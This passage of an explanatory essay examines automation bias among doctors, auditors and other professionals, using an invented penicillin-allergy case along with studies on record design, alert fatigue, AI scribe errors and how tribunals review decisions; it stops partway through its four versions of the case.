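# Professional judgment, information systems and automation bias in law

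## Professional judgment, information systems and the bodies that review decisions

Doctors, nurses, lawyers, auditors, judges and officials base many of their decisions on what a computer shows them, such as a patient's record, a warning, a risk score or a computer-generated draft. This usually helps, but professionals sometimes rely on what the computer shows, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking available evidence that points the other way. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can become a legal issue when a patient sues or a regulator brings a case against a nurse. The courts and tribunals that hear such disputes also depend on computer records to find out what happened.

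An invented example, the allergy case, illustrates most of the difficulty. A doctor working nights admits a patient who has a chest infection and is too confused to answer questions. The doctor prescribes penicillin. The allergy field in the patient's electronic record is marked "none known", so the prescribing software, which checks each new prescription against that field, displays no alert. A scanned letter further down the same file, written several years earlier by a consultant at another hospital, describes the patient's bad reaction to penicillin. The doctor does not open the letter, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction to the drug.

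The field and the missing alert both reassured the doctor that night, but the software checked only the field, which was wrong, so the missing alert was not separate evidence. The only independent evidence in the file was the letter, which was stored as an image that this software cannot read. A real death in Wolverhampton involved similar circumstances. In *Margaret McNaughton*, the coroner, Lees (2025), found a "gross failure" where a doctor prescribed a penicillin-based antibiotic with no sign of having checked for allergies. The admission records listed no allergies, but the hospital's web portal listed penicillin.

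### Why professions have room to judge

Professional judgment is a trained person's weighing of the facts of a case under standards that do not settle the answer by themselves. The Financial Reporting Council's *Professional Judgement Guidance* (2022) quotes an auditing standard that defines it as applying "relevant training, knowledge and experience" to decide what is appropriate in the circumstances of the audit. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, takes a similar view. Its *Good medical practice* "isn't a set of rules", and doctors have to work out for themselves which of its standards apply to the situation they face.

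A regulator's standards leave much open because rules cannot settle every case. Wallander and Molander (2014), in *Disentangling Professional Discretion*, describe professional rules as taking the form "if this, then do that" and observe that either half can be vague. They borrow an image from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which discretion is the hole in a doughnut, which can be large or small, and the ring around it is the standards that authorities have set.

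They also divide a professional decision into two steps. The professional first uses an identification rule to classify the case from the information available (these symptoms indicate that disease), then uses a treatment rule to get from that classification to an action. Little is left to judge when both rules are precise, but the professional makes most of the decision when a rule only lists factors to consider, without weights.

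The allergy case looks strange on this scheme because both rules are about as firm as rules in medicine get. A past severe reaction to penicillin points to an allergy, and a doctor does not give penicillin to an allergic patient when another drug will do. The problem arose earlier, in the information used for the first step. A hospital can tell its doctors to check for allergies, but the doctor still has to decide how many pages of an old file to read at three in the morning, with other patients waiting. That decision is also professional judgment, though it hardly feels like it. The Financial Reporting Council takes the same broad view of audit. It counts decisions about how much time the work needs as judgments, along with decisions about whether a valuation is fair.

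Cases also differ in ways that rule-makers did not foresee. *Bin it or pin it?* (Huxtable, 2020) examines the ethical guidance issued in the first months of COVID-19 and concludes that guidance can inform and constrain professionals, but that they still have to decide what is best for the individual patient. The article opens with an old remark that a person who knows little about a disease will do well to follow clinical guidelines, while a person who knows it thoroughly might do better not to follow them slavishly. Something similar probably applies to advice from computers, which a specialist may sometimes need to reject even if a newly qualified doctor should nearly always follow it. Even a detailed standard needs a trained person to interpret it, which is why *Documenting significant professional judgements in an ISA (UK) audit*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, compares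 the auditor with a doctor choosing a treatment.

Society entrusts professionals with discretion, as Wallander and Molander put it, and so demands an account of how they use it. The General Medical Council expects doctors to be able to explain and justify what they did. An auditor may ask an expert for a view but, under the Financial Reporting Council's guidance, cannot delegate the judgment itself. Under the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors remain responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, while the people who create, test and update a tool remain responsible for that work. In 2025 the council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI, according to HSJ (2026), a health-service trade journal.

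Wallander and Molander record the main complaints about giving professionals wide discretion. It makes decisions less predictable, leads to like cases being treated differently, and lets front-line officials remake a policy that an elected government chose. Another complaint comes from psychology, where researchers have shown since the 1950s that simple statistical models can predict outcomes better than experts who assess each case individually. If a formula sometimes predicts better than the expert, a professional who sets a score aside is not necessarily exercising better judgment than one who follows it, and a rule that always rewarded independence would also do harm.

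### What the computer shows

An information system, in the broad sense used here, is any computer system that stores, selects, scores, recommends or writes material that professionals use to make decisions. Its output is what it shows them, and there are five kinds of output.

A record entry is a stored piece of information, such as the words in the allergy field. People make these entries, often by picking from a list, so an entry can be wrong even when it looks reliable. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) describes staff recording an allergy to penicillamine, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis and a rare liver disease, when they meant penicillin. In some systems, searching for "penicill" by drug name brings up only penicillamine, because penicillin is the name of a group of drugs. Other systems list both, with penicillamine on top. The wrong entry can then spread to other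 hospitals and surgeries through record sharing. NHS England found 315 relevant incident reports over three years. The patient died in one of these incidents, and staff caught the problem in the others before it did serious harm.

Records also list allergies that patients do not have, and this is far more common than the opposite error. About 6% of people have a penicillin allergy on their record, and NHS England cites an estimate that as many as 90–95% of these entries may be inaccurate. Patients with a recorded allergy get second-choice antibiotics, which can work less well against serious infections. A doctor who believed every recorded allergy would therefore also harm patients, though less visibly.

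An alert is a message that the system displays when it detects a conflict or a danger. Family doctors interviewed for *Management of penicillin allergy in primary care* described one that appears when they prescribe an antibiotic to a patient with a recorded intolerance. Some relied mainly on the system. Others asked the patient every time, including one who feared becoming "a little bit desensitised" to so many pop-ups and missing an important one. Doctors in *Rationalizing antibiotic prescribing for bacterial pneumonia in patients with reported penicillin allergy* valued the alert as a safety net but complained that it did not describe the patient's reaction, which took extra clicks to find. One consultant had the impression that more than half of junior doctors never checked.

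Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer's credit. This decision is only partly automated because a person makes it, whereas a spam filter sorts messages without a person deciding on each one.

The remaining two kinds are recommendations and generated text. A recommendation proposes a course of action, such as prescribing a particular antibiotic. Generated text is what a program writes for the professional to use, such as a draft note of a consultation. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) includes both among the current uses of AI in medicine, where it helps doctors choose treatment options and does some of the clinical documentation.

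These outputs enter a decision at different points. A record entry supplies information and leaves the doctor to draw the conclusion. A score partly classifies the case. When a system gives a recommendation, both of Wallander and Molander's steps are already complete, so a professional who wants to check it has to redo them. Once a doctor signs a generated note, it becomes part of the record, and the next doctor to open the file may be unable to tell which sentences a person wrote and which a person only accepted.

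### Who reviews the decision, and what they ask

A reviewing body is a court, tribunal, regulator, employer or panel that judges a professional's conduct or decision afterwards. Five legal forums matter most, and they ask different questions about the same facts. This section describes them as they work in England and Wales.

In a negligence claim, the court decides whether the care fell below acceptable professional standards and whether that failure probably caused the harm. NHS Resolution's *Advice for claimants* warns that the court can only award compensation and cannot discipline the practitioner or make anyone apologise.

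A disciplinary tribunal considers whether a professional is fit to practise now. The Nursing and Midwifery Council defines this as being able to practise safely and effectively without restriction. Doctors go before the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service (MPTS). According to the General Medical Council's *Referral for a hearing at the MPTS*, the service's decisions are fully independent of that council's investigations.

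In judicial review, a judge considers whether a public body reached its decision lawfully, not whether the decision was right. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that even if a claimant wins, the body may make the same decision again as long as it follows a lawful process.

The data protection regulator checks whether an organisation handled personal data lawfully, and some of the rules it enforces depend on whether a person took part in a decision or a machine made it alone. The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as the UK regulator on 30 September 2026 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

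In a criminal trial, the prosecution must make the jury sure that the defendant committed an offence. Computer records can be a large part of the evidence, as they were when nurses stood trial in Cardiff over the recording of patients' blood tests.

The doctor in the allergy case could do well before one of these bodies and badly before another. Even if the patient sued and won damages, a tribunal might still find the doctor fit to practise, because the General Medical Council does not treat every departure from its standards as serious, and it takes account of the working environment and how the doctor responded to the concern. A doctor who has since changed how they read files is in a better position before the tribunal than one who insists that nothing went wrong. In the negligence claim, that change would not affect whether the care that night was good enough. Judicial review would be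 an unlikely route for this patient. It suits cases such as an official refusing someone a benefit based on a score.

### Two directions of deference

Deference to computers can occur at two moments, and different people pay for it.

A professional may trust the system when making a decision. The doctor in the allergy case did, and the patient was harmed. The Financial Reporting Council describes a less serious example. A trainee auditor runs software that picks out "high-risk" entries in an organisation's accounts, and it selects several because the finance team posted them at a weekend. She knows from earlier work that this team often works weekends, but she plans extra checks on all of them because a specialised program has marked them as unusual. Nobody is hurt, but audit time is spent on the wrong entries.

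A body that later reviews the decision may trust the system over the professional. In a variation on the allergy case, the doctor tells a disciplinary panel that they looked through the patient's correspondence and the letter was not there. The hospital's access log lists the letter as available on that date and has no record of the doctor opening it. The doctor may be misremembering or lying, or the log may give the date on which a clerk scanned the letter, even though the ward's computers did not display it until someone filed it a week later. If the panel treats the log as a full account of what was on the screen, it will never find out which explanation is correct, and this time the professional bears the consequences.

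The panel may well be right to believe the log. The system recorded it at the time, while the doctor is recalling one night among many and has a career at stake. Following the system is often sensible for the doctor on the ward, too. Unlike that doctor, the panel has time to ask how the system works and knows which document turned out to matter. But knowing this can make a letter that was one item in a long file look, at the hearing, like the only one.

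Reviewing bodies that defer to information systems may also encourage professionals to do so. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people sometimes follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Whether this reduces their responsibility depends on who reviews the decision. If panels readily accept "the system showed no allergy" as an answer, but treat a dismissed alert as close to proof of carelessness, then a doctor who is thinking about the hearing as well as the patient has a reason to follow the output even when the evidence in the file supports a different decision.

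## How records and data systems shape what a professional sees

The doctor in the allergy case had a computer file in which one entry was easy to see and a letter was hard to find, but the computer gave no advice. The people who design a record system and those who have already written in it influence decisions in this way well before any software makes a recommendation.

### What comes first

People who see one explanation early tend to fit later facts to it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and a record system can cause it just by the order in which it displays information.

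When a patient arrives at an American emergency department, a nurse types a few words about the reason for the visit, and the doctor can read them before seeing the patient. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied how those words affect doctors' decisions, using 108,019 visits to veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Breathlessness in such a patient may come from the heart, or from a blood clot in the lung, which is dangerous and needs its own tests. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in only 4.1% of the visits.

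Doctors tested for a clot in 8.8% of the visits where the line mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% of the others, after adjustment for differences between the patients. When they did test in the heart failure visits, they did so about 15 minutes later. Yet roughly the same share of both groups turned out to have a clot within 30 days (1.2% and 1.1%), so the mention of heart failure did not indicate a lower risk of a clot.

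The study was observational, and nurses did not add the words at random. Some patients may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart trouble had returned, in which case the doctor was responding to the patient rather than the screen. Ly and colleagues cannot exclude this. The gap in testing is much better supported than their other finding, that doctors diagnosed fewer clots in the emergency department itself when the line mentioned heart failure. The raw percentages imply only about two such diagnoses in that group, compared with the ten or eleven that the other group's rate would have given.

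Flagging some items also changes how a professional sees the rest. When audit software marks some entries as "high-risk", the unmarked ones start to look safe, even though the software may never have tested them for the problems they contain.

### Fixed fields and defaults

A form can record only the answers its designers foresaw. A doctor who reads "None known" in an allergy field cannot tell from the entry whether a nurse asked and the patient said no, the patient was too ill to answer, or nobody asked.

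Gitau's *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes a similar loss in the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Specialists diagnose it partly by counting plasma cells, and they can disagree about whether a borderline cell is one. In Gitau's example, a program calculates a 52% probability that a cell is a plasma cell but displays only the label "plasma cell". The same label would appear for a cell that every specialist would agree on.

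A default is a value that the software fills in before the user does anything. Accepting it takes no effort, while changing it takes a few keystrokes and some thought about the right number. The user may also take the default to be the hospital's view of what is normal.

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, tested default opioid quantities in a randomized trial at 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx, New York. At half of the sites, the software filled in 10 tablets on each new prescription for common opioid painkillers. The other sites kept their old settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank. Prescribers at all sites could change the number.

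The trial covered 21,331 patients. At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. It also rose at the other sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, so about half of the increase would probably have happened without the default. Bachhuber and colleagues put the effect of the default at 7.6 percentage points after adjustment, and patients did not need significantly more repeat prescriptions. Many prescribers ignored the default, since nearly half of the prescriptions at those sites were still for more than ten tablets.

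Removing a default also affects prescribing. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* reports that tablets per prescription fell 15% once prescribers had to choose a number themselves instead of starting from 20. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* reports that the average prescription after surgery was 35% smaller over the five years after a hospital system lowered its default, though opioid prescribing was falling across Connecticut in the same period. Smaller prescriptions were probably better for most of these patients, but a badly chosen default would presumably have influenced prescribers in the same way.

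### Text copied from old notes

Most American medical record systems require a new note for each visit and each day of a hospital stay. The note has to be complete, so the quickest way to write it is to copy the previous note and update what has changed. Any sentence the writer does not recheck then appears under the new date and the new writer's name.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured how much of the text in medical notes repeats earlier text in the same patient's file. They analysed every note written about adult patients in one Pennsylvania health system from 2015 to 2020, more than 104 million notes on almost two million people. Their program checked each note ten words at a time and marked any run of ten that had already appeared in that patient's file, which amounted to 50.1%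 of all the text. Slightly more than half of the copied text came from the same author's earlier writing and the rest from someone else's. In four common types of note, the copied share grew from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020.

The method misses paraphrase, so it probably undercounts repetition. But some text that seems to come from a colleague may come from a standard template that both writers used. The figures also describe only one health system, which has many trainees.

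All this copying makes files long. Steinkamp and colleagues calculate that a doctor with ten typical patients in a day would have about 85 single-spaced pages to read, half of them repetition. Skimming is a sensible response, but it makes the one new sentence easy to miss. Copying also multiplies errors. Steinkamp and colleagues describe "viral copies of errata" that become impossible to correct because there are too many of them and the software offers no way to mark a statement as wrong.

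### An earlier writer's opinion

A note also conveys its writer's view of the patient, sometimes through a single verb. The teaching article *Beyond Words* compares a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain" and one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The second wording presents the pain as the patient's claim, which the next doctor may doubt.

The two phrases come from an experiment by Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018), reported in *Do Words Matter?* They wrote two notes about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. One note used neutral language and the other used stigmatizing language of a kind they had seen in their own hospital's records. They randomly assigned 413 medical students and junior doctors to read one of the notes.

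Readers of the stigmatizing note thought less well of the patient, averaging 20.3 on an attitude scale from 7 to 35, against 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The junior doctors also chose how to treat his pain, and those who had read the stigmatizing note chose less intensive treatment, averaging 4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7. These figures come from the journal's *Correction to: Do Words Matter?*, which replaced slightly different ones. Because readers were randomly assigned to a note, it is hard to attribute the gap to anything except the wording. But the patient was hypothetical, so readers could not hear from him directly, as they could have with a real patient.

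It is unclear how common such language is. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found it in one in 40 hospital admission notes, and in one in 15 for patients with diabetes. It was more common in notes about Black patients than white patients. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a more recent large study that found rates between 42.8% and 59.1%, depending on the type of note. Much of the difference between the two studies presumably comes from what the researchers counted, since the first used a deliberately short list of words.

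### Alerts that doctors dismiss

An alert works only if the reader expects it to be worth the interruption. When most alerts turn out not to matter, doctors learn to close them quickly, including the few that do matter. This is usually called alert fatigue.

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts, which warn that two medicines may be harmful together. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

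Overriding a drug interaction alert is often correct. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, pharmacists reviewed patients' charts at five Australian hospitals and found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200, or about one in 186, had harmed the patient. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 American primary care prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The inappropriate overrides included combinations that put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. An override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how careful a doctor is.

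Most recorded penicillin allergies are probably wrong, so most of the alerts they trigger are false alarms. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding these alerts and then override true ones too. In the studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians overrode between 46% and 95% of allergy alerts, and reviewers judged at least 63% of those overrides appropriate. In the allergy case, a correct record would have triggered an alert, but the tired doctor might still have closed it.

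Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied what causes the fatigue by following 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at New York health centres over three and a half years. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year (that a patient was due a vaccine, for instance) and about 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder they received per visit. Repeated reminders for the same patient lowered the likelihood further.

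The number of patients made no difference, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over the following months, as it should have if people grow numb to a message with time. Acceptance seems to depend on how many messages compete for attention at once and how many of them the clinician has seen before. The evidence on drug alerts is weaker, because these clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had almost no room to fall. Timing matters too. A hospital doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and being asked to update something else.

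### Notes and summaries written by AI

An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and uses the transcript to draft a note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. Other tools summarize an existing file. In both cases the program selects what to include, and the reader sees the note or summary without the material left out.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in California in 2024, in which 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts. By their ratings, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, and 11.5% contained invented content. In addition, 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as wrongly stating that the patient had diabetes. Separate data on 960 notes showed that doctors had signed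 14.9% without changing a word. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, since two-thirds of the rated drafts had no faults. But these doctors were volunteers who knew they were in a pilot, and doctors who have used a scribe for a year may read less closely.

Published error rates vary a good deal. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports invented content in 42 of 100 summaries and omissions in 47. However, few of the errors were dangerous, and the model was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *Beyond human ears* points out that some researchers count only false statements as hallucinations, while others include inconsistencies and omissions.

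Some mistakes in AI-drafted records are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, from a Dutch cardiology clinic, describes a scribe that transcribed the heart drug nebivolol as a Dutch phrase meaning that the patient reported no fun. Other mistakes would look normal in many files. The same clinic once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, although the patient had only described their cancer treatment. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that "severe" replaced "moderate" in the description of a narrowed heart valve. In a test consultation described in SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), a clinician suggested a splint and then decided on a wrist brace, but the scribe recorded the splint as applied.

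In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe, which used video as well as sound, on 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines. It got 98% of the entries right, but in one interview it recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". In Britain, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patients' organisation Healthwatch England has found scribes making errors in both. Stanciuc counts 27 scribes in use, none regulated as a medical device.

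These tools can also pass on errors made by others. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes, and found 11 of them in one product's notes and 12 in the other's. Nearly all the mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, as opposed to the clinician's, reached the notes. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) planted unsupported diagnoses in patients' records and had an AI model summarise the records. In the 14 cases a clinician reviewed, the diagnosis appeared in seven summaries, and in five of those the clinician thought it likely to lead to needless tests or a change in treatment. The researchers picked the cases so that about half would show the problem, so the result doesn't measure how often it happens, but it shows that a summary can make one doctor's unsupported guess part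 of the patient's history.

Readers may underestimate how much a summary affects them. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study outside medicine, people saw AI summaries alongside reviews written by other users. Most were sceptical of the summaries and ranked them below the reviews, yet the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as people recognised. Distrust of AI alone did not protect them, but these were ordinary readers with little at stake. An immigration officer or social worker who reads a summary before a long case file has a duty to check the summary, which may help.

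### Why a wrong record is hard to catch

When a person or system recommends a drug, the doctor knows it is a suggestion and can compare it with the patient's history. People often follow wrong recommendations anyway, but they know they have a choice to make. An entry in the patient's record, however, looks like a fact about the patient, and it is part of the history the doctor would use to check a recommendation.

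Most entries also have no visible author. A doctor who reads "None known" in an allergy field can't tell whether the person who entered it spoke to the patient or clicked past the question. There is also nobody to ask, as there would be if a colleague had said "I think she's fine with penicillin." The system may store a name and a time, but a doctor on a night shift is unlikely to look for them.

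Copying an entry from an earlier note makes it look independently confirmed. Suppose that a doctor who takes an allergy history gets it wrong for one patient in twenty. If three doctors each take the history afresh and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong for only one patient in 8,000. If the second and third copy from the first, all three notes will be wrong for one patient in twenty. Either way, the file may show three matching notes by three doctors. An AI summary of that file would add a fourth matching entry without anyone asking the patient again.

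Investigators can make the same mistake. When nurses in Cardiff were tried over blood-test records, the prosecution believed the computer records were true and complete, according to an account for the Royal College of Physicians by an expert witness at the trial.

### What records add to memory

Records also prevent many mistakes, and the letter that would have prevented the harm in the allergy case was itself a record. The patient was too confused to talk, so without a file the doctor would have known nothing about earlier drug reactions.

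Memory and conversation leave out a lot. When Menz and colleagues reran their 100 interviews through the scribe with audio only, omissions rose from 10 to 358. The scribe got the strength and form of a medicine right only 28% of the time, compared with 97% with video, mostly because nobody had read the label aloud. The team had tuned the scribe for video, which exaggerates the gap somewhat, but anyone relying on the conversation alone would have lacked the same details.

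Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying text from earlier notes as a rational response to badly designed software, because a fact that still matters becomes hard to find unless someone carries it forward. Notes of telephone calls contain little copied text, but they average only 42 new words each, and a reader has to open many of them to piece together what happened. A ban on copying would scatter the history further. The researchers would prefer a single shared document that staff correct in place, with the old versions kept.

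Notes were also unreliable before AI. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes missing data as particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians in a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries, one written by AI and one by a doctor, without knowing which was which. They scored the AI versions lower for completeness, higher for conciseness and the same in total. They trusted the doctors' versions more often, fully accepting 95.5% of them and 85.3% of the AI versions.

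The evidence on alerts is more mixed. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* cites research linking computerised decision support to reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors, though many such errors never hurt anyone. For drug interaction alerts, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients and found that the alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. A more selective approach did better in a randomized trial in nine intensive care units, which AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* summarises for nurse managers. When the software showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations, staff gave patients 12% fewer of those combinations.

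## What automation bias is, and what it is not

A wrong record can mislead even a perfectly careful doctor, so being misled by a computer is not enough to count as automation bias. Researchers agree on the core idea but define its limits differently, and whether the doctor in the allergy case showed automation bias may depend on the definition.

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation, where researchers saw cockpit crews using automated systems as shortcuts when making decisions. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it as people's habit of treating a machine's prompts as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental rule of thumb, such as "if the allergy field is clear, the patient is safe". Researchers still use this definition widely, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*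 (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023).

Later definitions differ slightly. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied the term to the errors that this habit causes. A doctor who skips the file and happens to be right therefore shows automation bias under the 1996 wording but not under the 1998 one. Cummings's 2004 definition added contrary evidence, which the person "disregards or does not search for". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users who "overly rely" on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The word "overly" adds a judgment about how much reliance would have been right.

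The common core is following an output, or its silence, in place of checking evidence that was available and pointed the other way.

### Commission and omission errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, separates two kinds of error. A commission error is a wrong action taken on the system's advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the computer recommended it. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no warning, as when a pilot misses a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows but the autopilot does not announce.

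Kazim and Tomlinson associate omission errors with systems that give alerts and commission errors with systems that give recommendations. The allergy case has elements of both. The doctor prescribed penicillin partly because the field read "none known", and looked no further partly because no alert appeared. A record entry is neither an alert nor a recommendation, so terms that researchers developed for cockpits fit it loosely.

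It is also hard to tell whether a computer caused an omission error, because people miss things without computers too. A tired doctor might have overlooked the same letter in a paper file. Skitka gave 80 students the same simulated flying tasks, and half of the students had an automated aid. Those with the aid missed far more of the six events that it failed to announce, so the aid had made them less watchful. This comparison cannot be made for a single error by one doctor on one night.

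### Mental shortcut or excess trust

Psychologists explain these errors in two ways. The shortcut account is that people save effort where they can. Once the computer has given an answer, checking the gauges feels like doing the work twice, even to people who don't especially trust computers. The trust account is that people follow the computer because they overestimate its abilities, and perhaps think it more capable than themselves.

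The accounts lead to different predictions. If people are only saving effort, most errors should disappear once somebody shows them the contrary evidence, but people who trust the computer too much should still follow it.

Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane and smelling smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student chose 18 times which engine to shut down, as Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. A choice that followed the computer scored +1, and one that followed the gauges scored −1. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source they were told was more reliable. Two other scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, gave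 averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at other evidence, not because they look at it and discount it. This is good evidence for the shortcut account, but it has some limits. The results were averaged across students, some of whom leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. The students also had exact reliability figures, which professionals rarely have. In the car and nuclear scenarios, many preferred whichever source told them to do something, so some commission errors may reflect a preference for acting more than any attitude to computers.

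The flight simulation results also fit poorly with a simple version of the trust account. Students underestimated how often the aid's instructions were correct, guessing about 82% when the real figure was 94%, yet they often followed it when it was wrong. But students who believed the aid made them more accurate, or relieved them of responsibility, made more errors of both kinds.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that provides stronger evidence for the trust account. Participants saw how a stranger had behaved before, then decided whether to cooperate with the stranger in a game. Among those who judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled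 as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These participants had looked at the evidence and formed a view, so saving effort can't easily explain why some abandoned it.

Both accounts may be right about different situations. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise work in which Skitka's group found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when the contrary information was easy to see. When it was harder to obtain, attention and effort mattered more. A hospital's remedy therefore depends on the cause. Moving the consultant's letter to the top of the file would help a doctor who was saving effort, but might do little for one who trusted the allergy field over any letter.

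### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues turn these two explanations into two types of automation bias. In the weak form, which they regard as a kind of negligence, the person never looks at the contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person sees it and follows the output anyway. This is deference, which they define as treating another's judgment as more authoritative than one's own simply because of its source.

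Their example of the weak form is close to the allergy case. Final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system that sometimes gave wrong advice, and they followed it partly because they looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

For the strong form of automation bias, Jovchevski and colleagues use a study by Rosbach and colleagues. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted AI advice that contradicted their own first answer. This made the estimate better 29 times and worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 worse estimates as automation bias.

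That way of counting is questionable, because the experts did much the same thing in all 67 cases. A reviewer of the article raised the related objection that an expert who is unsure and knows the system has a good record may be quite rational to follow it. If so, strong automation bias would cover only people who are confident that the system is wrong and still follow it, and there may be very few of them.

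Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do, however confident or unsure the user feels. They give the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few gig workers, but follows the rating anyway because the system is usually accurate. This is a convincing case of bias because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system about this applicant. The pathologists may have had no such reason, so the example shows that strong automation bias can exist, but not that all 38 of the worsened estimates were cases of it.

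The two forms are also hard to tell apart in practice. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, when people look at contrary information and still follow the computer, there is little evidence on whether they give the information too little weight or fail to take it in. A hospital's access log might record that the doctor had the letter open for eight seconds, but not whether the doctor read the line about penicillin.

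Both forms require contrary evidence that the person could have used. Jovchevski and colleagues set a fairly demanding test for this. The evidence must have been accessible without unreasonable burden, and a person with the expertise expected in that role must have been able to recognise, with proper effort, that it contradicted the output.

### Four versions of the allergy case

**The doctor never opened the letter.** This looks like weak automation bias, since any doctor who read the letter would have understood it. But the letter must also have been accessible, which depends on the file. A letter listed third among five documents was clearly accessible. One among two hundred scans, all titled "correspondence", may not have been, and in that case the problem lies more with the file's design. The output must also have influenced the doctor's failure to open the letter. A doctor who never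 reads old letters, whatever the allergy field contains, is careless, but that carelessness has little to do with computers.

**The doctor read the letter and discounted it.** Whether this is strong automation bias depends on the doctor's reason. If the doctor had also found a note that the patient later took penicillin without trouble, setting the letter aside would be professional judgment, even if it turned out badly. If the doctor discounted the letter only because the allergy field is usually right, Jovchevski and colleagues would call it bias. The letter was a reason to doubt the field for this patient, and the field's general accuracy does not remove that doubt.

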